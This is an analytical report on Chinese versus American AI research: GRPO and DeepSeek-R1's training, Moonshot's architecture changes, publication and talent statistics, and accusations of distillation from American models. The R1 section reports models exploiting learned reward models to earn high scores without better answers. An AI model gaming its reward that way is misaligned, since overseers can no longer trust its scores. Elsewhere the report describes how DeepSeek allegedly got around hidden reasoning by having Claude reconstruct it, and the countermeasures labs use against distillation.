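The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that GRPO needs two copies of the model in memory where PPO needs three, but usually needs many more answers per question. DeepSeek generated 64 for each question in its first experiments. The textbook also describes biases in how GRPO calculates advantages, one of which comes from dividing by the standard deviation. If seven of eight answers are correct, the wrong one gets an advantage of −2.65, so an occasional mistake on an easy question has a larger effect than a typical failure on a hard one.

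GRPO's first gains were useful but modest. It raised a model with 7 billion parameters from 46.8 to 51.7 percent on MATH, a set of competition problems. It became influential after DeepSeek used it to train R1, and academic researchers now use it routinely. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026), for example, uses it with the same right-or-wrong rewards and credits DeepSeek. GRPO extends an American algorithm by simplifying it, but a simplification that lets researchers run such experiments with little computer memory can change what a field works on.

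### How DeepSeek followed o1

When OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024, four months before R1, it disclosed that the model had learned to reason through large-scale reinforcement learning, and it printed examples of the reasoning. These were important hints for competitors, but OpenAI did not publish the algorithm, the rewards or the training problems. It also chose not to show users the model's raw reasoning, citing competitive advantage as one reason.

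DeepSeek already had part of what it needed. It had published GRPO seven months before o1, in work on the same kind of mathematical reasoning. By December 2024 it also had an internal version of R1 good enough to generate training examples for V3. It had to work out the rest for itself, including what to reward and whether the model needed human examples of reasoning.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) first describes an experimental model called R1-Zero, which the company trained from the base version of V3 without worked examples written by people. To set the rewards, a program checked the final answers to mathematics problems and ran the model's code against test cases. A further reward encouraged the model to put its reasoning between markers, separate from the answer. DeepSeek avoided learned reward models for these tasks because it had found that, in long training runs, a model learns to earn high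 scores from them without giving better answers.

At each training step, R1-Zero answered 32 questions 16 times. Training lasted 10,400 steps, so the model wrote about 5.3 million answers. Its score on AIME rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent, and to 86.7 percent when DeepSeek took the most common of 16 answers to each question. Its answers also grew longer, and it began to check its work and try other approaches, though nobody had shown it how. When DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length after 8,200 steps, both accuracy and answer length jumped.

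R1-Zero was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese in the same answer. DeepSeek therefore built R1 in several stages, and tested the model after each one:

| Version | What the stage added | AIME 2024, percent | Following instructions (IF-Eval), percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | Reinforcement learning only | 77.9 | 46.6 |
| Dev1 | A few thousand examples of readable reasoning | 59.0 | 71.7 |
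| Dev2 | Reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks | 74.0 | 72.0 |
| Dev3 | Selected answers, plus writing and other general data | 78.1 | 78.1 |
| R1 | Reinforcement learning that included people's preferences | 79.8 | 83.3 |

The readable examples made the model better at following instructions but much worse at mathematics, and further reinforcement learning recovered most of the loss. In the last stage, DeepSeek used learned reward models for helpfulness and safety, but only for the final 400 of 1,700 steps, because the model started to exploit them when they were used for longer.

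By the companies' own measurements, R1 scored higher on AIME than o1 had when OpenAI announced it (79.8 percent against 74.4), but lower on a test of graduate-level science (71.5 percent against 77.3). R1 hardly improved on V3 at software engineering, where checking each answer took too long for large-scale training.

OpenAI originated the reasoning model, and DeepSeek set out to match it. DeepSeek benefited from knowing that the approach worked. Its base model was also trained on web pages that included answers from OpenAI's models, which DeepSeek says was unintentional. But DeepSeek had no published method to adopt, so it had to work out its own. OpenAI has not released its method, so outsiders can't tell whether DeepSeek rediscovered it or found a different way to get a similar result.

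DeepSeek made the method available to researchers outside the large laboratories by explaining how it had trained R1. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) described the work again in *Nature*. R1 comes closer to originating an idea than any other Chinese work so far, because it changed what many people worked on, even though the goal came from OpenAI.

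### Moonshot's changes to standard parts

Moonshot has concentrated on parts of the Transformer and its training that most developers had left unchanged. One is the optimizer, which calculates how to change each parameter after a training step. DeepSeek trained V3 with AdamW, the usual choice. In 2024 Keller Jordan, an American researcher, published an alternative called Muon in a blog post. Muon evens out each update so that a few directions don't dominate it.

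Jordan had tested Muon on small models. Moonshot adjusted it for large ones and used it to train Kimi K2, which has just over a trillion parameters. A failed run of that size would have wasted a great deal of compute. Such work can easily go uncredited. *Linear Attention Architectures* (2026), a course project at ETH Zurich, used Muon in its experiments and cites Jordan's post for it. That is the correct reference for the invention, but it doesn't credit Moonshot for showing that Muon could train a very large model.

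Kimi Delta Attention addresses the same memory problem as latent attention, but it uses a form of linear attention, which replaces the growing cache with a memory of fixed size. In the simplest version of linear attention, the model can add to this memory but can't overwrite anything, so old and new information interfere. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) describes two earlier improvements. The delta rule lets the model edit what it has stored, and a learned forget gate lets different parts of the memory fade at different rates. Moonshot combined the two, limited how fast the memory can fade to keep the calculation stable, and alternated three of these layers with one layer of full attention, so only one layer in four needs a cache that grows with the text.

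In *Complex KDA* (2026), European researchers analyse and extend Kimi Delta Attention, with funding from the European Commission and the Swiss National Science Foundation and computing time on public supercomputers in Germany, Italy, Portugal and Spain. In 2023, one would have expected Chinese researchers to be extending a Western design instead.

Attention residuals are the most ambitious of Moonshot's changes. In a standard Transformer, each layer receives the sum of all earlier layers' outputs, weighted equally. If 100 earlier layers contributed equally, each would make up 1 percent of the total, so a useful result from an early layer can get lost, a problem Moonshot's researchers call dilution.

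Their remedy is to apply attention to the layers themselves. As *Depth Memory* (2026) sets out, the input to layer l becomes

a_l = Σ α_(l,i) v_i,

where v_i is the output of an earlier layer i. The weights α add up to one, and they depend on how well each earlier output matches a query that layer l has learned. Suppose three earlier outputs have match scores of 2, 0 and 0. The same formula that ordinary attention uses turns these into weights of about 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11, so the layer works mostly with the first output. Because storing every output takes a lot of memory, Moonshot also designed a cheaper version that adds up the outputs within blocks of layers and applies attention to the blocks.

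It is too early to say how important this will be, but at least one other developer has adopted it. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a model report from November, describes the block version with eight layers per block. If most laboratories adopt the change, Moonshot will have replaced a component that nearly every deep network has used for a decade. By the tests above, that would be much closer to origination than anything Moonshot has done so far.

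### ResNet and the nationality of an idea

The component Moonshot wants to replace was invented in Beijing. Before 2015, adding more layers to a neural network often made it worse, because very deep networks were hard to train. Kaiming He, Xiangyu Zhang, Shaoqing Ren and Jian Sun, at Microsoft's Beijing laboratory, solved this by adding each block's input to its output. A block with input x then computes x + F(x) and has to learn only the correction F. Their network, ResNet, had up to 152 layers and won the main image-recognition contest in 2015.

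ResNet's residual connection was original by any test. Researchers across the field adopted it, and Google's team put it around every layer of the Transformer. The Transformer is the most famous Western invention in AI, and one of the ideas that made it work came from four people who had earned their first degrees in China and were working there.

Chinese researchers in Beijing developed ResNet while working for Microsoft, an American company, which paid for the research. The title page gives their affiliation only as "Microsoft Research", so someone going by that might well record ResNet as American, although it is Chinese by place of work. The claim that researchers in China only adopt ideas was already wrong in 2015 if ResNet counts as Chinese, and a Western record that includes ResNet includes work done in Beijing by Chinese researchers.

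Current statistics have the same problem. The AI Index from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) assigns a model to each country where an author's institution is based. Its separate count by organisation lists DeepMind's research under Google. Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of the index, credits the United Kingdom with just one notable model in 2025, although DeepMind is in London.

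### Counting papers, citations and models

No list of famous methods can cover a whole field, and whoever writes the list chooses what goes on it. The AI Index gives a broader view:

| Measure | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Share of AI publications, 2024 | 17.8% | 7.3% |
| Share of citations to AI publications, 2024 | 20.6% | 12.6% |
| Papers among the year's 100 most cited, 2021 | 33 | 64 |
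| Papers among the year's 100 most cited, 2024 | 41 | 46 |
| Notable AI models, 2025 | 30 | 50 |
| Share of AI patents granted, 2024 | 74.2% | 12.1% |
| Share of citations to AI patents, 2010–24 | 29.8% | 51.9% |

China leads by a wide margin in quantity, while the United States leads on most measures meant to capture importance. The difference is clearest in patents, where China receives six times as many new grants but American patents are cited far more. The American lead in highly cited papers shrank from 31 papers in 2021 to five in 2024.

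Each of these figures has a weakness. The index counts only papers in English, and it could not assign a country to 39 percent of those from 2024. If the unassigned papers had the same mix of countries as the rest, China's share would be 29 percent and America's 12 percent. A paper with authors in several countries counts once for each country, so the ten places with the most papers in the 2024 top 100 have 155 credits between them. Hong Kong, which the index lists separately from China, has 15 of these credits.

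The list of notable models comes from Epoch AI, whose staff choose models that set a new record, have historical importance or attract many citations, and continue to add models retrospectively. The chapter gives 50 American and 30 Chinese models for 2025, while Stanford HAI's web summary gives 59 and 35. The American total is about 1.7 times the Chinese one in both versions, so the discrepancy doesn't affect the comparison. The count doesn't measure how much others learned from each model. DeepSeek has four entries for 2025 and OpenAI has 19, but few people would say that outside researchers learned five times as much from OpenAI's models that year.

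Conferences give more recent evidence, because much of the important work in machine learning appears there before it reaches a journal. Praas, Balland and colleagues (2025) analysed the papers accepted at NeurIPS, the largest AI conference, for the website AI World. They found that China had become the largest contributor of any region and was still growing the fastest. AI World also reported that the three best papers had lead authors from Alibaba's Qwen team, Princeton and the University of Washington.

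The pattern at ICLR, another leading conference, was similar in April 2026. According to AI World's *Most ICLR papers written in China* (2026), Chinese institutions accounted for about 40 percent of author affiliations on ordinary papers and about 30 percent on the 4 percent of papers chosen for a talk. For American institutions, the shares were about 30 percent on ordinary papers and 40 percent on talks. Reviewers may favour familiar names and topics, but the difference is large enough to suggest that American papers were stronger on average. China is clearly originating ideas as well as adopting them, since its institutions accounted for about 30 percent of affiliations on the papers chosen for talks.

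### What secrecy does to the evidence

Publication counts mostly measure university research. Academic institutions produced 68 percent of AI publications in 2024, and industry produced under 12 percent. But industry made 87 of the notable models released in 2025, and universities working alone made one. A country could therefore lead the world in papers and have little part in building the best models.

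Companies have contributed less to the most influential public research. Industry alone produced 17 of the 100 most cited papers from 2021 and 19 of those from 2022, but only six from 2024. Developers withheld the training code for 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the parameter count, amount of training data or training time for several of their largest systems.

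This probably makes America look weaker in the citation figures than it is, since the most secretive laboratories are American and the leading Chinese ones still publish detailed reports. But it is unlikely to explain the whole change. Between 2021 and 2024 the United States lost 18 places in the top 100, while papers from industry alone lost 11, so even if all 11 had been American, seven of the lost places would remain unexplained.

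Secrecy also makes it harder to tell who had an idea first. DeepSeek is credited with latent attention and GRPO because it published them. An American laboratory may have found something similar earlier and kept it private, in which case the public record overstates Chinese originality. The record can also understate Chinese influence, because a university group that uses GRPO cites DeepSeek, but a company that builds latent attention into a closed model doesn't have to disclose it. The strongest test of who originated an idea is whether competitors changed their practice, but outsiders often can't see what the most important competitors do.

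## How much of China's position rests on copying

A developer can catch up with a rival by rebuilding the rival's method, as DeepSeek did when it worked out its own way to train a reasoning model after OpenAI announced o1. A developer can also train a model on the answers of the rival's finished model, which is called distillation. This requires only the ability to query the rival's model, not knowledge of how the rival built it. American officials who accuse Chinese companies of copying usually mean distillation, and some of them think it explains most of China's progress.

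### Rebuilding a method

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines whether a developer with a tenth of the leaders' compute can keep up with them. Several Chinese laboratories are in that position. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Z.ai combined.

One of Epoch's examples is AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting the three-dimensional shape of a protein. Within seven months, a small academic team had a similar system, RoseTTAFold. The team knew the broad outline of DeepMind's design but not the exact architecture or training methods. RoseTTAFold scored about 80 percent on a measure of how closely predicted shapes match real ones, compared with 90 percent for AlphaFold 2, and may have needed only half as much compute.

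Reasoning models spread in much the same way, and some laboratories that followed o1 used much less compute than OpenAI did. Epoch estimates that R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ calculations to train and guesses that o1 took ten times as many.

Epoch doubts that this is enough to overcome a tenfold difference in compute. Even a follower that understood a new model completely on the day it came out would have to train its own, which might take three months, and the leader would keep improving in the meantime. In practice the follower also has to find out which details matter, and that work and the training time could by themselves account for much of a lag of four to eight months. MiniMax and Z.ai still spend far more compute on experiments than on their final training runs, which they wouldn't need to do if they could simply follow someone else's method.

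### How distillation works

The word originally had a narrower meaning. A language model calculates a probability for every possible next token, and in the original form of distillation, a smaller model learns to match all of those probabilities. Companies that sell access to closed models don't reveal them, so an outsider has only the finished text to work with. The usual procedure is:

1. The developer collects prompts, such as programming problems or questions about contracts.
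2. It sends them to the stronger model, called the teacher, and stores the answers.
3. It throws out bad answers, for example by running the code or by having another model score the text.
4. It trains its own model, the student, to predict the teacher's answers token by token. This is called supervised fine-tuning.

Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described a small project of this kind in a November 2024 paper. They selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model, made 10,750 examples in two languages and used these to further train one of Alibaba's Qwen models. Reuters found the paper in a review of more than 300 Chinese documents, and NDTV published the Reuters report as *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* in November 2026. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the method is attractive because a company pays for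 an expensive answer once and can train on it as often as it likes.

The answers are most useful if they include the teacher model's reasoning, which American companies now mostly hide. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), DeepSeek got around this by asking Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step.

Distillation is good at teaching a model the form of an answer, such as how to lay out a proof, when to check a result, and which software tool to try next. The student model also picks up the teacher's phrases, which is why some Chinese models have introduced themselves as Claude. Lambert, in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, thinks distillation helps most when a laboratory moves into a new subject. His example is a test of research-level physics on which American models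 are far ahead. A few good answers from an American model would give a Chinese team a starting point.

After that, the student model needs reinforcement learning, which trains it on its own attempts at tasks. Another model's attempts are a poor substitute. In an earlier Interconnects article, *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Lambert explained that generating these attempts takes most of the compute. The developer also has to build practice tasks that the model can't cheat on and reliable ways to grade its answers.

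Training on distilled examples can make reinforcement learning more effective. Suppose a model solves a type of problem once in 1,000 attempts. If it tries each problem 16 times, as R1-Zero did, it will succeed at least once on fewer than 2 percent of the problems, and it learns nothing from the rest. If distilled examples first raise its success rate to one in ten, it will succeed at least once on 81 percent of them, which gives it many more problems to learn from during reinforcement learning.

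The examples are convenient but not essential, though. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), a blog post by a researcher at the AI company Zyphra, points out that R1-Zero learned to reason without them. A developer can also have its model attempt each problem many times and train it on the best answers, which works but wastes compute. The researcher, whose own company distils, thinks the big gains come from reinforcement learning. Lambert agrees, and expects distillation to matter less as that stage of training grows.

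Choosing a teacher model is also difficult. Researchers have found cases where training on a strong model's answers made the student model worse, and Lambert says the best teacher is often an unexpected, smaller model.

### How much compute it saves

DeepSeek ran the best-known public experiment itself. It used about 800,000 examples, most of them written with the help of R1, to train several smaller Qwen models. Epoch compares the results:

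| Model | Parameters used per token | AIME, percent | MATH, percent | GPQA, percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 |
| Qwen 32B | 32 billion | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
| Qwen 14B | 14 billion | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 |
| Qwen 7B | 7 billion | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 |
| Qwen 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 |

The largest student model kept about nine-tenths of R1's score on AIME, the harder mathematics test. The smallest kept little more than a third, though it did much better on MATH, so MATH results alone would overstate how much ability distillation can transfer to a tiny model. Epoch calculates that distillation saved several times the pre-training compute on GPQA and more than a hundred times on MATH.

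The evidence is thin for a wider range of abilities. Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute, beat the best open models of its size on several tests after training on a sixth as many tokens. Its developers used distillation along with other methods, so distillation could have cut the number of tokens needed by at most a factor of six. As another clue, voters preferred OpenAI's GPT-5 to the much cheaper GPT-5 mini only about 56 percent of the time, though OpenAI's small models do worse when a task needs a lot of factual knowledge.

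Epoch guesses that distillation reduces the compute a laboratory needs several-fold, but probably not tenfold. If the reduction were threefold, a laboratory with a tenth of its rival's compute would perform as if it had almost a third, which would help it considerably but still leave it behind.

Even this may overstate how much copying helped the best Chinese models. The students in the table were small models trained on the outputs of a much stronger one. Kimi K3 is far larger and was already good at most of what it could have learned from Claude, so Moonshot probably had less to gain.

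### The accusations

In 2024, Microsoft's security researchers saw people with alleged links to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data from OpenAI's service, according to Just Security, a law and policy site. On 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. In June it accused Alibaba of running a larger campaign through almost 25,000 accounts from 22 April to 5 June, according to Reuters' *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*.

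Lambert estimated the amount of text involved by assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. The last column applies his assumption to each company:

| Company | Exchanges alleged by Anthropic | Estimated tokens |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 1.5 to 4 billion |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 34 to 85 billion |
| MiniMax | 13 million | 130 to 325 billion |
| Alibaba | 28.8 million | 290 to 720 billion |

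For comparison, the supervised fine-tuning data for Olmo 3 came to about 20 billion tokens. Lambert thinks the MiniMax and Moonshot data could have improved their models noticeably, while DeepSeek's would have had a negligible effect. He may underestimate DeepSeek's. A few thousand well-chosen examples were enough to make R1 readable and much better at following instructions, so a small dataset can matter if it teaches a model something it lacks. Anthropic's count also includes only the traffic it detected to its own models.

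Anthropic says it traced the accounts through internet addresses, shared payment methods and details that matched the public profiles of Moonshot's senior staff. It was still watching MiniMax's campaign when it released a new Claude model, and MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Outsiders can't verify most of this. Some independent evidence comes from the words and phrases that models overuse, which suggest that DeepSeek switched from OpenAI's models to Google's as a source of training text. Epoch isn't sure how much weight to give this evidence.

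The US government has gone further than Anthropic. On 22 July, six days after Moonshot announced Kimi K3, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios wrote that the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable to develop K3, according to SiliconANGLE's *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI* (2026). Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reports that Kratsios also defended what he called legitimate distillation, because the administration wants to support open models.

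On 8 September, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI published their own allegations in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They named six companies, adding StepFun, Z.ai and Alibaba to the three Anthropic had already named, and called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy. They also described DeepSeek's $5.6 million training cost as misleading because it leaves out the cost of the distilled data.

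The agencies infer from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is the core of these companies' work. But scale is evidence of the companies' effort, and only weak evidence of how much their models improved. Some of the details are also odd. The agencies list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled to train R1 and V3, though OpenAI released GPT-5 seven months after R1 came out. They may have meant later versions of R1 and V3. Their list for Moonshot includes one of OpenAI's open-weight models, which anyone can download.

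### The replies

None of the six companies answered requests for comment on the advisory, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. The fullest official reply had come in July, after Kratsios's accusation, in the Chinese Ministry of Commerce's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026). The ministry said there was no evidence and accused Washington of a double standard, saying many American companies had distilled Chinese models. It also argued that Chinese models follow American ones too quickly for distillation to explain them, and that some already lead the world. The timing is a fair argument against distillation from the newest American models, but Chinese companies could have learned from older ones.

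Chinese officials were less absolute in private. At talks in Chengdu the same month, they defended distillation as a standard technique but said they were open to acting against it where it amounted to intellectual property theft, though they promised nothing concrete. Chinese developers have since asked their regulator where ordinary use of a foreign model ends and organised collection of training data begins.

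Distillation isn't illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict its use for building competing models in their terms of use. The Zyphra researcher sees some hypocrisy in the complaints about it, because in his view Western laboratories also distill from human experts. They pay companies such as Scale, Surge and Mercor to have these experts solve problems and write down their reasoning, and then train on the results.

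Reuters' sources disagreed about how much distillation has helped Chinese models narrow the gap. A US official said Washington considers it the main reason, while two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. All three were anonymous, and each side had an obvious reason to prefer its own answer, so it makes sense to check the claim against the models themselves.

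### Skills that American companies block

If Chinese models got most of their ability by copying answers from American models, they should be weak at tasks American models refuse. Hacking is the best test because Anthropic's filters block advanced requests for help with attacks. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* finds support for the accusation of copying in ExploitBench scores. The leading American models averaged 76 percent with their safeguards off, while Moonshot's K3 scored 32 percent. Moonshot could have collected many ordinary programming answers from Claude but very few working attacks.

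Other results don't fit so well. The agencies say the company Z.ai took billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, yet CAISI's tests put Z.ai's GLM-5.2 a little over four months behind in hacking and six months behind overall. The British institute's estimate that open models trail by four to seven months also came from hacking tests (Clark, 2026, *Import AI 465*), and that lag is about the same as the one in general ability. DeepSeek V4 did badly at hacking, but it did just as badly at abstract puzzles, which no American company blocks. K3's poor result may reflect a general weakness on hard tests.

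Moonshot has also shown that it can train a model to hack. It removed hacking material from the training of K3.1 Pro to limit misuse, and reported a score of 81 percent on its own test of finding and exploiting software flaws. A similar version that kept the material scored 90.5 percent, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. Moonshot's test may be much easier than ExploitBench, so these scores can't be compared with ExploitBench scores. But the company evidently had useful training material for a skill that Claude's filters were supposed to keep from it.

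Chinese models reason well even though American companies hide their models' reasoning. This is weaker evidence against copying than it seems, because a developer can ask a model to reconstruct its reasoning, as Anthropic says DeepSeek did.

### Students that pass their teachers

A company that copies another can get ahead of it at particular skills, though people sometimes argue otherwise. A student model that starts from good examples and then gets a lot of reinforcement learning of its own can end up better than the model it learned from. R1 beat o1's announced score on AIME, and voters preferred K3 to Fable 5 for building the visible parts of websites. This happens inside American companies too. Lambert recalls a period when Claude Sonnet was better than the larger Claude Opus, largely because Anthropic had distilled Sonnet well from versions of Opus.

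K3's wins over Fable therefore don't rule out that Moonshot distilled Fable, but they do show that Moonshot added something of its own. No Chinese model has yet passed the best American model overall. Dependence on American models' answers would explain this, but so would having much less compute.

The dates make it doubtful that Fable contributed much to K3. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, the US government suspended access to it until early July, and Moonshot announced K3 on 16 July. The agencies say Moonshot extracted significant Fable data to train K3. Lambert thinks Fable probably had no effect on K3, because developers add distilled examples near the start of a long training process that includes more data, more filtering and extensive reinforcement learning. Both could be right if Moonshot collected the data too late for it to help much.

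Mowshowitz thought distillation from Claude, probably including Fable, was clearly part of the story of K3 but "clearly nothing close to the whole story". K3 was much larger than its predecessors, which explained many of its gains. Its preliminary score on the Epoch Capabilities Index also fell exactly on the earlier trend for Chinese models, so there was no sudden jump to attribute to Fable. But the trend itself could include years of steady help from American models, which is hard to rule out.

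Copying is better described as one of several factors in China's position than as the main reason for it. If distillation brings the several-fold saving that Epoch considers plausible, it is an important factor, especially for a laboratory short of chips. But it can't explain Chinese companies' own changes to model design, or why some models do about as well on blocked skills as on the rest.

### What flows back to the West

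The most important flow in 2023 was open weights from America to China. The Straits Times' *China's rush to dominate AI comes with a twist* reported that the Chinese start-up 01.AI topped a ranking of open models that November with a system that used some of the technology in Meta's Llama. Its founder, Kai-Fu Lee, replied that most other AI companies did the same, and that 01.AI had trained the model from scratch on its own data.

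Model weights now go mostly from China to the United States, where developers train their own models on the output of Chinese models as well as using those models directly. Thinking Machines trained the base version of its Inkling model independently, then used text generated by Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to start supervised fine-tuning, according to Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox*. If Moonshot trained K2.5 partly on answers from Anthropic's Claude, some of what Thinking Machines learned from K2.5 originally came from Anthropic.

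Sequoia, which invests in AI companies, complains that American developers may lawfully train their models on the output of Chinese open models but not on that of GPT or Claude. A Chinese company that ignores the terms of use can therefore train on the output of better models than an American start-up that obeys those terms.

Western developers also adopt Chinese methods, as Mistral did with latent attention. Epoch thinks these exchanges leave the balance roughly unchanged, because the leaders learn from their followers' papers too. Distillation is the main exception, since the leaders gain less from training on the outputs of weaker models.

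### If access were cut off

Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, but Chinese developers reach it through resellers. These resellers spread requests over many accounts and cloud services, and open a new account when Anthropic bans one. One such network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once.

The agencies want American companies to check customers' identities and look for accounts that run day and night at full capacity. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists less visible measures, such as shortening the reasoning shown to a suspected distiller, varying the style of answers, or switching the customer to a weaker model without saying so. The Next Web objects that a customer flagged by mistake would get worse answers and have no way to know.

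Lambert thinks a complete block is close to impossible as long as companies sell access to their models for use in other software. They could keep their best models for their own products, but they would lose customers. He thinks restricting chips would be easier to enforce and far more effective.

If a block did work, Chinese laboratories would have other options. They could hire experts to write examples, as Western companies do, though this would cost more and take longer. The Zyphra researcher sees no shortage of suitable people in China. The laboratories could also use one another's open models as teachers, which may set them back less than it seems if the strongest model often isn't the best teacher.

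Small laboratories would suffer most. Interconnected's June 2026 post *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* argues that independent companies distil because they lack data, while those inside large internet groups can use data on their customers' behaviour. It also noted that Anthropic hadn't caught any of the large groups distilling. Alibaba has since been accused of it, which suggests that even a company with a great deal of data finds Claude's answers worth distilling.

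The lag would probably grow most in skills that American models had only just acquired, because nobody else could supply good examples. A block might eventually push Chinese laboratories toward more original work. The Shanghai Jiao Tong researchers warned in their paper that relying too much on distillation could stifle innovation and leave developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs. A block would make little difference to the use of AI in Chinese industry. Beijing's manufacturing policy encourages distillation to produce small, cheap models for factories, and a Chinese teacher model is good enough for many of those.

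## Where leading AI researchers train and work

Whether Chinese laboratories could do without American models depends partly on their researchers. In September 2026, Damien Ma and Binyi Yang of Carnegie China, part of the American think tank Carnegie Endowment, reported that more of the world's top AI researchers now work in China than in the United States. Three years earlier, the United States had been well ahead. Their study, *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, continues a series that began with a 2019 conference. Many claims about AI talent in the two countries come from that series.

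### Counting authors at one conference

Ma and Yang treat anyone with an accepted paper at NeurIPS 2025 as a top researcher. They call these authors the "Navy Seals" of the field, an exaggeration for a group of 25,677 people. They traced 10,280 of them from first degree to current employer. Stan (2026), in *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds*, explains that the career histories come from OpenReview, the conference's submission website, where researchers fill in their own details.

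The study defines a researcher's country of origin as the country where they earned their first degree. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist who grew up in Sichuan and earned her first degree at Princeton, would therefore count as American.

The table adds the exact shares from The Information's *China Leads U.S. in Top AI Talent, Study Finds* and figures based on the head counts from Hindustan Times' *The two-horse AI talent race*.

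| Authors at NeurIPS | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Working in China | 27.1% | 40.6% |
| Working in the United States | 46.4% | 34.2% |
| First degree in China | 46% | 57% |
| First degree in the United States | 20% | 13% |
| Chinese graduates who work in China | 57% | 69% |
| American graduates who work in the United States | About 90% | 89% |

Roughly half of the rise in China's share came from a larger supply of Chinese graduates and half from more of them staying in the country. If only 57 percent had stayed in 2025, as in 2022, China's share would have been about 34 percent instead of 41. Foreigners contributed almost nothing to the rise. Of the roughly 4,100 researchers working in China, 97 percent took their first degree there, compared with 34 percent of the roughly 3,500 working in the United States.

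The American share of NeurIPS authors fell between 2022 and 2025, but the number working in the United States probably didn't. If both samples are representative, about 4,500 of the 9,617 authors in 2022 worked in the United States and 2,600 in China. By 2025, the number in the United States had about doubled to 8,800, while the number in China had quadrupled to 10,400.

Some of the study's other figures are easy to misread. Ma and Yang give the United States a net gain of 2,145 researchers in 2025 and China a net loss of 1,729. These figures match the difference between the number of people who work in a country and the number who took their first degree there, so they include moves from decades ago. Ma and Yang also report 30 Chinese graduates working in the United States for every American graduate working in China, down from 46 in 2022. This ratio leaves out Chinese researchers who return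 home, because someone who studied in Beijing, took a doctorate in Pittsburgh and went back is a Chinese graduate working in China. IANS's *China struggles to lure foreign AI talent despite incentives* describes the American graduate in the ratio as a researcher who made the reverse move, which could suggest that hardly any Chinese researchers go home.

The size of the change since 2022 is also less certain than the decimals suggest. For the same 2022 conference, Sheehan and Zhuang's *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (2025) gives 42 percent for American institutions and 28 percent for Chinese ones. By those figures, America's share fell by eight points instead of 12, while China's gain is about the same with either starting point. The method of looking up authors has also changed. MacroPolo, the think tank that ran the series until it closed in 2025, used LinkedIn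 and personal websites, according to its *Methodology for Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0*. Authors who keep a full OpenReview profile may be a different mix of people.

### Who stays in America and who goes back

Chinese researchers who were already established in the United States have mostly stayed. In 2025, Sheehan and Zhuang looked up the 100 Chinese graduates in the 2019 sample who were at American institutions that year. Eighty-seven were still at American institutions, ten had gone to Chinese ones and three were elsewhere. Of those who stayed, 41 worked for companies, more than half of them for the largest technology firms, and 40 were professors.

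A loss of 13 people in six years is about 2 percent a year. At that rate, American laboratories would keep most of these researchers for a long time. But the number of NeurIPS authors has nearly tripled since 2022, so the people who were there in 2019 are a small and shrinking part of the field, and the balance between the countries increasingly depends on where newcomers go.

New Chinese AI researchers increasingly stay in China. In the 2019 sample, 56 percent of Chinese graduates were at American institutions and 37 percent at Chinese ones. *The Economist* made its own count from more than 4,000 authors at NeurIPS 2025. According to VnEconomy's Vietnamese report on the count, *Trung Quốc áp đảo nguồn nhân lực AI toàn cầu*, the share of Chinese graduates who stayed in China rose from 30 percent in 2019 to 68 percent in 2025. Among those who went abroad to study, the share who returned rose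 from 12 to 28 percent. The 2025 figure for staying is almost the same as Ma and Yang's, but both come from the same conference, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent sources would be.

The return rate of 28 percent doesn't conflict with Sheehan and Zhuang's ten in 100, because the two figures cover different groups. Sheehan and Zhuang followed a fixed group who already had places in America in 2019, and by 2025 many of them were professors or had long careers in companies. *The Economist* looked at everyone with a paper in 2025, including people who had only recently finished their studies abroad and had less to give up by leaving.

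According to AI Index figures reported by Fortune (2026), the number of AI scholars moving to the United States has dropped by 89 percent since 2017, and by 80 percent in the past year alone. Arrivals had therefore fallen by a little under half before the past year. The sudden drop may partly come from incomplete recent records, so it would be sensible to wait for another year's data. More researchers still enter the country than leave. Fewer arrivals are also compatible with Ma and Yang's finding that the share of Chinese graduates among researchers in America rose by four percentage points between 2022 and 2025, because that share includes researchers who were already there.

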